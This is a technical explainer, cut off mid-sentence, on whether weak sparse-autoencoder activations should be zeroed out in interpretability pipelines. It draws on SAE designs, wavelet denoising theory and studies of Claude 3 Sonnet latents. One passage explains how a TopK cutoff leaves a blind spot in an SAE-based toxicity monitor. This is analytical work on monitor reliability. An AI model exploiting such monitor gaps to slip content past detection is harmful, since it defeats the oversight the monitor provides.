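# Should weak feature activations be thresholded away in interpretability pipelines?

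## What a weak activation is and where pipelines remove it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to turn thousands of unlabelled numbers into a short list of active units that a person can inspect. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept. On a given piece of text, most units are zero, a few are strongly active, and others may be only slightly above zero. Many analysis pipelines set these small values to zero or ignore them. Whether that is justified depends on what the small values represent.

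### Directions, superposition and interference

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries, according to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's models. Most SAE work concerns the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

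Single entries of this vector rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis a concept corresponds to a direction φ, and the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each α is the strength of one concept on this token. Below, a "feature" is a concept that the model itself represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples.

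A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra features by using nearly perpendicular directions. This causes interference, a small response to one feature along the direction of another. Suppose the directions for "bridge" and "harbour" each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. If a text about a bridge activates the "bridge" direction at strength 8, measuring the vector along the "harbour" direction gives 0.8, even though the text mentions no harbour. With thousands of features, many such overlaps can add up or cancel out.

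### Encoding and decoding

An SAE tries to recover the features and their strengths from x. Its encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix E and adds a bias b, which gives one number for each unit of the SAE's dictionary. A nonlinearity σ then decides which units count as active, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

a = Ex + b  
f = σ(a)  
x̂ = Df + c

The numbers in a are the pre-activations, and those in f are the activations. Each column of D is the learned direction of one unit, and c is a constant vector. Many papers call the units "features". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call them latents in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from what the model represents. "Latents" is the better term because the two may not match. Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe, and those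 in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to a million latents.

Training an SAE trades off accurate reconstruction of x against having few active latents. The designs in use differ mainly in σ, which determines whether small values are kept or set to zero.

### Five nonlinearities

The oldest sparse autoencoder design for language models combines the ReLU function, max(0, a), with an L1 penalty. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU removes only negative values. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that small positive values get through, and the penalty has to hold them down. But the penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it also pushes large values below their proper size, an effect known as shrinkage.

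Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strongly. A Gated SAE computes a gate value gᵢ and a magnitude mᵢ for each latent. It outputs ReLU(mᵢ) where gᵢ is above zero, and zero elsewhere. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, which largely removes the shrinkage.

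The JumpReLU design puts the cutoff in plain sight:

fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

Training learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. A Gated SAE whose two paths share their directions is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) argues for the jump on the grounds that a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent. ReLU lets those low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias b would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine value by the same amount.

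TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest, with no threshold on size. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-4. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the number kept can vary from token to token.

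The table follows five invented pre-activations through these rules.

| Rule | Output for 5.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.05, −1.2 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.05, 0 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.5 | 4.5, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every θ at 0.5 | 5.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ at 1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5.0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 5.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |

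The second and third rows show what statisticians call soft and hard thresholding. Both remove the same three values, but soft thresholding also subtracts the cutoff from the values it keeps. The fourth row keeps the 0.2 but removes the 0.9 because each latent has its own θ.

BatchTopK selects values across a batch, so the example needs a second token. Its pre-activations are 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.1 and −0.5, and k is again 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 5.0 from the first token and 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 from the second. It removes the first token's 0.9, which TopK kept, because the second token has three larger values. To avoid this dependence on other tokens when the SAE is in use, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule after training with a single threshold θ for all latents. They set θ to the average, over many batches, of the smallest value that survived.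 For this one batch, θ would be 3.0.

### Three measures

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In the two-token example it is 2, although one token has one active latent and the other has three. The number varies more across real tokens. On GPT-2 Small, a BatchTopK SAE activated one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the model's vector and the SAE's version. Papers usually divide it by the error of always guessing the average vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The difference x − x̂ is the SAE remainder, and it can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

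Loss increase is the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when x̂ replaces x. Unlike reconstruction error, it reflects whether the later layers depend on the part of x that x̂ leaves out. Gao and colleagues expressed it in terms of training compute. With their 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

An SAE can do better than another on one error measure and worse on the other. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK rebuilt the vectors more accurately than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but had the smaller loss increase only at the sparsest, k = 16. A cutoff that adds little squared error may therefore still change the model's behaviour considerably.

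### Weak by which measure?

A weak activation is a small but nonzero latent value. In this literature, "small" can mean small in absolute terms, small relative to the latent's maximum, or low-ranked among the latents active on the same token.

An activation can easily be weak by one of these measures and strong by another. Suppose the latent at 0.9 in the table never exceeds 1.2 on a large sample of text. Its activation is small next to the 5.0, but it is 75% of the latent's own maximum and ranks second on the token. A flat cutoff of 1.0 deletes it, while a cutoff at 10% of the maximum keeps it, as does TopK with k = 2. Now suppose the latent at 5.0 can reach 80. The 10% rule deletes its activation, even though it is the largest on the token.

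None of the three is obviously right. Absolute size has no fixed scale. McDougall and colleagues note that the raw length of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A plot in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the learned JumpReLU thresholds for Gemma 2 2B also vary within each layer and appear to rise with depth. A share of the maximum allows for differences between latents, but the maximum depends on the sampled texts. Rank depends on the other activations on the same token, so an activation of 0.9 can rank second on a token where few latents fire strongly and two-hundredth on a token where many do.

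An activation's small size also doesn't determine what it means. Templeton and colleagues found that latents matched their labels less reliably when they fired more weakly, and suggested that interference might be one reason. Activation strength might also track the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the text might concern a related idea. For example, their Golden Gate Bridge latent seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The dictionary could also be imperfect, or the label slightly wrong.

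### Where small values disappear

Pipelines first remove weak activations in the trained nonlinearity, which is also the most important place they do so today. *Gemma Scope 2* focuses on JumpReLU. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK and keeps 50 or 100 latents per token. Its SAE for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 latents, so more than 99.8% of them are set to zero for each token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained with BatchTopK and then run with a fixed threshold. Transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a model sublayer's output from its input, also remove weak activations this way. The Gemma transcoders listed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) use JumpReLU or TopK.

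An analyst can also apply a cutoff afterwards, to the nonzero activations the SAE produces. This kind of removal is the easiest to see and undo. Templeton and colleagues, whose ReLU SAEs had no built-in threshold above zero, mention setting activations below some level to zero.

Labelling also excludes weak activations, although it leaves their values unchanged. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers commonly collect the texts that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with examples from its top 20 texts. *Qwen-Scope* describes the same approach, using texts that activate the latent strongly. The resulting label is based on strong activations but is applied to weak ones too, where nobody has checked it. Researchers can include weak activations when labelling, as Gao and colleagues did for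 one of their tests by building explanations from a random sample of a latent's nonzero activations.

The last place is the alarm level of a monitor, a program that checks certain latents and raises a flag when one exceeds a set value. The Qwen Team built a simple monitor for toxic text. They picked latents that fire more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and they flag a text if any of these exceeds a level ε on any token. On English text, the detector had an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The team set ε to 0, but TopK had already zeroed all but the 100 strongest latents on each token. A toxicity latent ranked 101st therefore can't trigger the flag on that token, however large its pre-activation was.

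### Who chose the cutoff

Most current SAEs therefore apply a cutoff before any analysis starts, and no one judges at any stage whether a particular small value is noise. In a TopK SAE, the developer picks k. In a JumpReLU SAE, training sets each θᵢ, guided by a sparsity target that the developer picks; *Gemma Scope 2* offers targets from 10 to 150 active latents. People who download an SAE usually keep its cutoff. For example, the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) use two public SAE collections with their released thresholds.

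"Removing weak activations" can therefore mean two things. An analyst may discard some of the values that survived the nonlinearity, those just above θ or near the bottom of the top k. Or the analyst may accept the removal the nonlinearity has already made, rather than go back to the pre-activations or use an SAE with a lower cutoff.

Some researchers would discard weak activations, arguing that most are interference or false positives, which make latents harder to interpret and contribute little to the reconstruction. Others would keep them, arguing that small values carry real information, individually or together, and that a cutoff destroys it before anyone knows its purpose. A third group would select activations by their attribution and the purpose of the analysis, rather than by size. Attribution is an estimate of an activation's effect on an output, commonly calculated as the activation's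 size times the output's gradient.

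## What denoising theory proves about cutoffs

In the early 1990s, before SAEs existed, statisticians recovering curves and images from noisy measurements proved under what conditions setting small values to zero brings the result closer to the truth. Their theorems make precise the idea that weak values are mostly noise, and also show what is lost by deleting them.

### The Gaussian sequence model

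Most of the theory concerns one simple setting, the Gaussian sequence model:

yᵢ = θᵢ + σzᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

Each θᵢ is a true value that the analyst wants to know, and yᵢ is a single noisy measurement of it. The zᵢ are independent random draws from the standard normal distribution, so about two thirds of the time the noise moves a value by less than σ. The analyst knows σ but not the θᵢ. Most of the θᵢ are zero or close to it and a few are large, but nobody knows in advance which ones. (In this section θᵢ is a true value, not a JumpReLU threshold, and σ is a noise level, not a nonlinearity.)

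Much of the interest in this model came from wavelets. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a sum of short wiggles at different positions and scales. A curve with a few sharp jumps needs only a few large wavelet coefficients, whereas random noise spreads evenly over all of them. In *Wavelet Shrinkage*, Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues clean a curve by transforming it, pulling every coefficient towards zero, and transforming back. On their test curves, this removed nearly all the visible noise and kept sharp features sharp, while a spline fit blurred the jumps and a Fourier fit left much of the noise. Because the transform's directions are perpendicular, the squared error of the coefficients equals the squared error of the curve, so we can study the coefficients alone.

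### An oracle that sees the true values

Suppose the only choice for each coefficient is to keep yᵢ as it is or to replace it with zero. Keeping it leaves the noise in, and the expected squared error is σ². Deleting it removes the noise along with the signal, and the squared error is θᵢ². An adviser who could see the true values would therefore keep a coefficient only when |θᵢ| is larger than σ. Statisticians call this imaginary adviser an oracle. Its total expected error, or risk, is

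min(θ₁², σ²) + min(θ₂², σ²) + … + min(θₙ², σ²)

Keeping a measured value gives an expected squared error of σ², whatever the true value is. Deleting a true value of 3σ gives an error of 9σ², so the oracle keeps it. Deleting a true value of 0.5σ gives an error of only 0.25σ², so the oracle deletes it. Minimizing squared error can therefore justify deleting a weak value even when the analyst is certain it is nonzero, because the measurement is too noisy to be a better estimate than zero.

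Suppose 100 of 16,384 coefficients have a true value of 3σ and the rest are zero. The total is about the number of latents in the smallest *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries. Keeping every coefficient gives a risk of 16,384σ², deleting every coefficient gives 900σ², and the oracle's risk is 100σ².

No real procedure can copy the oracle, since it depends on the true signal, but it is still a fair benchmark. Donoho's *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* considers classes in which shrinking a signal's entries or flipping their signs always gives another signal in the class. For any such class, no estimator has a worst-case risk below the oracle's divided by 2.22.

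### Hard and soft thresholding

A practical rule has to decide from the measurement yᵢ instead of the true value. With a cutoff t, the two standard rules are:

hard: yᵢ if |yᵢ| > t, otherwise 0  
soft: yᵢ − t if yᵢ > t, yᵢ + t if yᵢ < −t, otherwise 0

These are the operations from the table of SAE nonlinearities, extended to negative values. They make different kinds of error. Bias is the gap between the true value and the estimate's average over many random draws of the noise. Variance measures how much the estimate varies around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

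When the true value is far above the cutoff t, hard thresholding has almost no bias and a variance of σ². Soft thresholding has the same variance but subtracts t every time, so its expected squared error is σ² + t². Near the cutoff, hard thresholding has a much higher variance. If the cutoff and the true value are both 4.4σ, the hard estimate is 0 half the time and above 4.4σ otherwise, which gives it a bias of about −1.8σ and a variance of about 7σ². The soft estimate changes smoothly as the measurement crosses the cutoff, so its variance is only about 0.3σ², but its bias is −4σ. Hard thresholding still has the lower expected squared error here, about 10σ² against 16σ².

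In *WaveShrink*, Bruce and Gao (1995) proposed semisoft shrinkage, a compromise that is less sensitive to small changes in the data than hard thresholding and less biased than soft thresholding.

Donoho preferred the soft rule because estimates tuned only for squared error tend to leave small ripples and blips in a curve, which scientists may mistake for discoveries. Donoho's examples are studies of the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle and of the cosmic microwave background. Donoho therefore wanted both low squared error and a guarantee against invented structure. If the noise could never exceed some bound δ, a measurement y would imply a true value of size at least |y| − δ. Soft thresholding at δ returns exactly that minimum, so it never overstates the size of a coefficient. Donoho proved that, among all rules with this property, it has the smallest worst-case error.

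### The universal threshold

Normal noise has no upper bound, but large values are so rare that one can choose a cutoff that n draws will probably not exceed. Donoho and Johnstone proposed

t = σ√(2 ln n)

The universal threshold, σ√(2 ln n), follows from the shape of the normal distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−t²/2σ²). At the threshold, that factor equals 1/n, and the chance that one pure-noise value exceeds the cutoff in magnitude is somewhat less than 1/n. The expected number of survivors among n such values is about 1/√(π ln n), which is below 1 and slowly approaches zero as n grows. The cutoff also grows slowly, from 3.7σ for a thousand values to 5.3σ for a million.

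For n = 16,384, the cutoff is about 4.4σ. If all 16,384 values were pure noise, an average of 0.17 would pass it, and about five runs in six would have none that passed. A cutoff of 3σ would let through about 44.

However, a true signal of 3σ survives the universal threshold only if the noise adds at least 1.4σ to it, which happens 8% of the time. The oracle would always keep it. The table gives the same calculation for other signal strengths, with expected squared errors in units of σ².

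| True value | Chance of deletion | Error, hard | Error, soft | Error, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1σ | 99.97% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2σ | 99% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 3σ | 92% | 8.6 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 4σ | 66% | 11.0 | 14.4 | 1 |
| 5σ | 28% | 7.4 | 18.5 | 1 |
| 6σ | 6% | 2.8 | 20.1 | 1 |
| 8σ | 0.02% | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1 |

Hard thresholding almost certainly removes the noise, but it does the most damage to moderate signals, from about 2σ to 5σ. Signals around 1σ are hardly worth keeping, and those at 8σ remain intact. Soft thresholding also distorts strong signals, because it subtracts 4.4σ from every signal it keeps.

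### The oracle inequality

How can such a rule be close to optimal? Johnstone, in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, describes an oracle inequality as a bound on an estimator's mean squared error in terms of the best possible choice, which nobody can know. Donoho and Johnstone proved one for soft thresholding at the universal threshold:

expected total squared error ≤ (2 ln n + 1) × (σ² + oracle risk)

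The proof uses two bounds on the expected squared error of soft thresholding for a single coefficient. With σ = 1 and t set to the universal threshold, this error is at most 1 + t² = 2 ln n + 1, where 1 comes from noise and t² from subtracting the full cutoff. It is also at most θᵢ² + 1/n, where θᵢ² is the error from deleting the coefficient and 1/n allows for noise that gets through. Together, these bounds limit each coefficient's expected squared error to (2 ln n + 1) × min(θᵢ², 1) + 1/n. Summing over all n coefficients gives a total slightly smaller than the stated bound.

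The inequality is useful because ln n grows slowly. With 16,384 coefficients the factor is 20.4, while keeping every coefficient can be thousands of times worse than the oracle when only a few are nonzero. The bottom row of the table shows that soft thresholding's error does reach this multiple of the oracle's on strong signals.

But a factor of 20 makes the bound loose. In the example with 100 signals of 3σ, the inequality guarantees a total squared error of at most about 2,060σ². The actual error is about 880σ² for soft thresholding and 860σ² for hard. Both are far below the 16,384σ² from keeping everything, but only slightly below the 900σ² from deleting everything. The guarantee holds even though the rule deletes about 92 of the 100 signals.

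Lowering the cutoff to 3.5σ reduces hard thresholding's total error to about 780σ² and keeps 31 of the real signals instead of 8, but it also lets through about 8 noise values. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a list of possible signals to investigate, but perhaps not to someone who will treat every surviving value as an established signal.

### Cutoffs that depend on the data

The main weakness of the universal threshold is that it depends only on n and σ, so it is the same whether ten coefficients carry a signal or half of them do. If n₀ of the n values are nonzero and n₀ is a small share of n, theory suggests a cutoff near σ√(2 ln(n/n₀)), which falls as signals become more common. Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues (2005) show in *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate* that a cutoff can also be too low. In their example, 10 of 10,000 values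 are nonzero, and the formula gives 3.72σ. Using 3.03σ, the formula's value for 100 nonzero values, raised the squared error from 38.8 to 221.1.

In practice n₀ is unknown, so the data have to supply the cutoff. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this.

#### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

Charles Stein found a way to estimate an estimator's squared error without knowing the true values. For soft thresholding with cutoff t and σ = 1, the estimate is a sum with one term per measurement yᵢ. A deleted value contributes yᵢ² − 1, which is its square minus the average contribution of noise, and a surviving value contributes 1 + t². Donoho and Johnstone's SureShrink picks the cutoff that minimizes this sum.

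For the five measurements 6.0, 3.0, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, the estimated error is 5 with no cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, the two remaining values contribute 1.64 each and the three deleted values contribute −2.07 together. The total is 1.21, and no other cutoff gives a lower one. The universal threshold for five values is 1.79. It deletes the same three values but subtracts more from the two large ones, which raises the estimate to 6.37.

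The method requires σ but not the number of signals. It searches only up to the universal threshold, so it never cuts more than that rule does, and it cuts less whenever many values are large enough that the subtraction would increase the error. It performs worse with very few signals because its error estimate is noisy. Donoho and Johnstone therefore added a preliminary test that switches to the universal threshold when the data look sparse.

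#### Control of the false discovery rate

When scientists test many hypotheses at once, the traditional approach is to limit the chance of making even one false discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead to limit the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. The universal threshold follows the traditional approach. Abramovich and colleagues show that it nearly coincides with the Bonferroni correction, the standard way to limit the chance of any false discovery.

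To turn this idea into a cutoff, the analyst chooses q, the share of kept measurements that may be noise, and sorts all n measurements from largest to smallest. For each rank k, the analyst finds the level that pure noise would exceed with probability qk/n. If all n measurements were noise, about qk of them would exceed that level. So if k measurements exceed it, no more than a share q of them should be noise. The cutoff is the level for the largest k at which the kth measurement reaches that level.

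Abramovich and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 values and q = 0.05, for which the universal threshold would be 4.29σ. With 10 real signals of about 5.2σ, the procedure set the cutoff at 4.02σ and kept 12 values, of which 2 were false. With 100 real signals of about 4.5σ, it lowered the cutoff to 3.54σ and kept 84 values, of which 5 were false. With many real discoveries, a few more false ones matter less, so the procedure can use a lower cutoff. When almost no values stand out, the cutoff can be slightly higher than the universal threshold. In this example, it is about 4.6σ when only one value is kept.

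This method needs σ and a choice of q. Abramovich and colleagues proved that, as problems grow larger and sparser, the worst-case error approaches the lowest possible for any q whose limit is at most one half. Above one half, the worst-case error grows, and q = 0.75 triples it for signals with few nonzero entries. A rule for listing discoveries is therefore also good for estimation, provided that true discoveries outnumber false ones.

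#### Bayesian shrinkage

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a description of which true values are plausible before any measurement. In *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, Johnstone and Silverman (2004) use a prior under which each θᵢ is exactly zero with probability 1 − w and otherwise comes from a broad distribution. They estimate w from the measurements, an approach called empirical Bayes.

A simplified case shows why w matters so much. Suppose every real signal equals exactly 3σ. A measurement of 3σ is then about 90 times as likely if the true value is 3σ as if it is 0. If 100 of 16,384 coefficients are real, the measurement still has only a 36% chance of being a signal, because so many zeros could have produced it. If half of the coefficients are real, the chance is 99%.

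The best estimate given the 36% depends on how error is measured. For absolute error, it is the posterior median, the middle of the distribution of plausible true values. The median is zero here, so using it deletes the measurement. For squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which is 0.36 × 3σ, or about 1.1σ. In Johnstone and Silverman's model, the posterior mean shrinks weak values strongly but leaves essentially all of them nonzero.

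Johnstone and Silverman's method needs σ and an assumed shape for the distribution of real signals, with tails heavy enough that it shrinks large values only slightly. It caps the cutoff at the universal threshold and chooses a lower one when signals appear common in the measurements. They proved that the method's error stays bounded for every possible signal and that, for sparse signals, the error falls at the best possible rate. *General Empirical Bayes Wavelet Methods and Exactly Adaptive Minimax Estimation* (Zhang, 2005) approximates the best rule of any shape that treats each coefficient separately. Johnstone and Silverman consider that approach sharper in theory but complex to implement.

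### How the rules compare

Johnstone and Silverman tested these methods on sequences of 1,000 values with σ = 1. They placed 5, 50 or 500 equal signals at random positions, set the rest to zero, and averaged the total squared error over 100 runs. The table shows some of their results. The rows for keeping everything and deleting everything are expected values that follow from the set-up.

| Method | 5 signals of 3σ | 5 of 7σ | 50 of 3σ | 500 of 3σ | 500 of 7σ |
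|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delete everything | 45 | 245 | 450 | 4,500 | 24,500 |
| Universal threshold, hard | 39 | 7 | 370 | 3,672 | 505 |
| Universal threshold, soft | 42 | 76 | 417 | 4,156 | 7,413 |
| Stein's estimate, soft | 38 | 43 | 202 | 829 | 835 |
| False discovery rate, q = 0.1 | 40 | 13 | 280 | 1,149 | 644 |
| Posterior median | 36 | 8 | 214 | 857 | 658 |
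| Posterior mean | 34 | 11 | 201 | 860 | 708 |

Hard thresholding at the universal level works very well when every signal is far above the noise. But when 500 of 1,000 values are signals of 3σ, its error is more than three and a half times that of not thresholding at all. Even with only 50 such signals, its error is nearly double that of the best methods.

The adaptive rules can also perform badly. Stein's estimate does poorly with a few strong signals, and the preliminary test can increase the error. With 50 signals of 4σ, the test led to the universal threshold and an error of 620, compared with 209 without the test. The false-discovery rule's error depends on q. With 500 signals of 3σ, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the error from 1,149 to 2,568.

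The posterior mean sets essentially nothing to zero, yet it has the lowest error in two of the table's five columns and is close to the posterior median in the others. Much of the benefit in squared error therefore comes from shrinking weak values, and deleting them is only one way to do that. Deletion has other advantages, such as leaving a short list of nonzero values and providing the guarantee against invented structure that Donoho wanted.

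In another experiment, on sequences of 10,000 values, Johnstone and Silverman varied the number of nonzero values from 5 to 10,000 and drew them uniformly between −5σ and 5σ. The universal threshold worked best for the sparsest sequences. When every value was nonzero, the best cutoff was zero.

### What the theorems promise

The theorems guarantee a low squared error, summed over all coefficients and averaged over repetitions of the noise. For the universal threshold, they also show that coefficients containing only noise will probably all be set to zero. They don't guarantee that most real signals survive or that a deleted value was noise. Because they measure error separately for each coefficient, they also don't show whether many weak signals could be detected together.

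The promise rests on these assumptions:

- Each measurement is a true value plus noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the true value.
- The noise is normally distributed. This matters most in the far tails, where the universal threshold lies.
- The analyst knows the noise level σ, or can estimate it well, and it is the same for every coefficient. For the oracle inequality, an upper limit on each coefficient's noise variance is enough.
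- The noise in different coefficients is independent. The optimality results for the false-discovery and empirical Bayes cutoffs use this. The oracle inequality does not, as Donoho states it for jointly normal noise with any correlations.
- Most true values are zero or very small. Without this the inequality still holds, but a high cutoff can do more harm than good.
- Errors in different coefficients count equally and simply add up, as they do when the underlying directions are perpendicular. An error of a given size is equally costly wherever it occurs.

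## The case for discarding weak activations

Denoising theory assumes a known noise level. Nobody has one for an SAE, so researchers who favour a cutoff rely on observations of weakly firing latents. If most weak activations are false positives that barely affect the model's output, a cutoff makes labels more trustworthy and lists of active latents shorter, with almost no loss.

### An Arabic-script latent

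The clearest measurement comes from a one-layer language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents on the model's 512 neurons. One latent responded to text in Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. A script is easy to test for because a program can recognise its characters. The researchers scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole, then compared the scores with the latent's activations.

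Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share, the latent's specificity, rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

Much of this gap arises because Arabic script is rare. For each Arabic-script token there are nearly 770 others, any of which could be a false positive. The 25% figure implies that an Arabic-script token is about 256 times as likely as any other token to make the latent barely active. That is strong evidence by most standards, yet three out of four of these weak activations are still on other tokens. For activations above 5, the ratio is nearly 38,000. Rarity has the same effect on any latent for a rare concept.

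Bricken and colleagues used an "expected value plot" to judge how much the false positives matter. The plot multiplies the number of tokens at each activation level by that level, so one token at 8 counts as much as sixteen tokens at 0.5. By this measure, most of the latent's total activation came from Arabic script.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the latent fires on 1,000 tokens, 200 at an activation of 0.5 with 25% specificity and 800 at 8 with 98% specificity. There are then 166 false positives, 150 weak and 16 strong, which make up 17% of the active tokens but only 3% of the total activation. A cutoff at 1 would remove 150 of the false positives. It would also remove 50 of the 834 correct activations, but only 1.5% of the total activation. Advocates of a cutoff have this kind of trade-off in mind. It looks attractive in the plot partly because activation size is treated as a measure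 of importance, which is a separate claim.

Some of the false positives may be accidents of training. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random initialization, then trained an SAE on that model. The second SAE's closest match to the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with the original but was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. A model can apparently represent Arabic script without all of the first latent's weak responses to other text.

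The pattern extends beyond this one latent. One of the researchers rated how well different parts of a latent's range fitted its overall interpretation, without knowing whether each set of examples came from a latent or a neuron. Higher activations fitted better. The researchers suggest that a latent's learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one. If it tilts 10 degrees towards an unrelated feature, the right feature at strength 8 produces an activation of 7.9, and the unrelated feature at the same strength produces 1.4. The tilt hardly changes the strong activations, but it adds errors to the weak range. A cutoff at 2 would remove many of those errors, though the direction would still be wrong.

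A latent can also appear unspecific because the test is flawed. Another latent in the same SAE responded to DNA sequences, and the test for DNA accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, but the test rejected many examples with weaker activations. The researchers read the examples on which the latent and the test disagreed, and the latent was right in all but two. Some sequences contained spaces. In another case, the latent fired on the punctuation just before a sequence, and switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. Setting a cutoff to maximise agreement with the test would have deleted correct and useful activations.

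### Four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

No list of characters defines a concept such as neuroscience. For their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which first appeared in 2024 and again in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues therefore used a language model as the judge. They chose four latents with simple interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then rated about 1,000 activations of each on this scale:

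- 0: the concept is irrelevant to the whole text
- 1: the concept is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a distant part of it
- 2: the concept is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the words near them
- 3: the concept clearly describes the highlighted words

The strongest activations all matched their interpretations well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers picked these latents because their meanings were clear, so the result may not hold for a typical latent in the dictionary.

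The ratings also depend on the label. The transit latent fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Those instructions match "transit infrastructure" poorly, but passing a part through a hole has something in common with passing a train through a tunnel. Templeton and colleagues cite them as an example of weak activations that keep some connection to the main concept.

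Their possible explanations for the falling ratings have very different consequences for a cutoff.

| Why specificity might fall | What a cutoff would delete |
|---|---|
| Overlapping directions cause interference | Responses to other features, though the model's later layers may receive them too |
| The SAE separates features imperfectly | Errors made by the SAE, perhaps with traces of features that lack their own latent |
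| Strength reflects the model's confidence | Cases in which the model is unsure whether the concept is present |
| The latent responds weakly to related ideas | The outer part of the concept, such as other San Francisco landmarks |
| The label is slightly wrong | Correct activations that the label fails to describe |

Weak activations are noise under only the first two explanations, and the study doesn't determine which of the five is right. Templeton and colleagues still didn't expect very weak activations to be "especially meaningful". They had observed that rounding small values to zero could make weak activations more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

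This is the most direct support for discarding weak activations in either Anthropic paper, but it is a passing remark with no threshold or error figure. The gain in specificity also doesn't favour the noise explanations over the others, because if the weakest activations fit the label worst, deleting them will raise the average fit whatever they meant.

A cutoff can also reduce sensitivity, because the latent will miss some texts that contain the concept. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, since it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. The studies therefore document the benefit of a cutoff much better than the loss of sensitivity. But when one latent misses a concept, another may still detect it. For example, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

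### Do larger activations have larger effects?

Both Anthropic papers argue that low specificity at the weak end matters less because large activations have more influence on what the model does. Bricken and colleagues explain why this holds in a one-layer model. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. After the layer where the SAE sits, only fixed matrices and a rescaling step remain. A latent with activation f therefore changes a token's logit by

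change in logit = f × w / s

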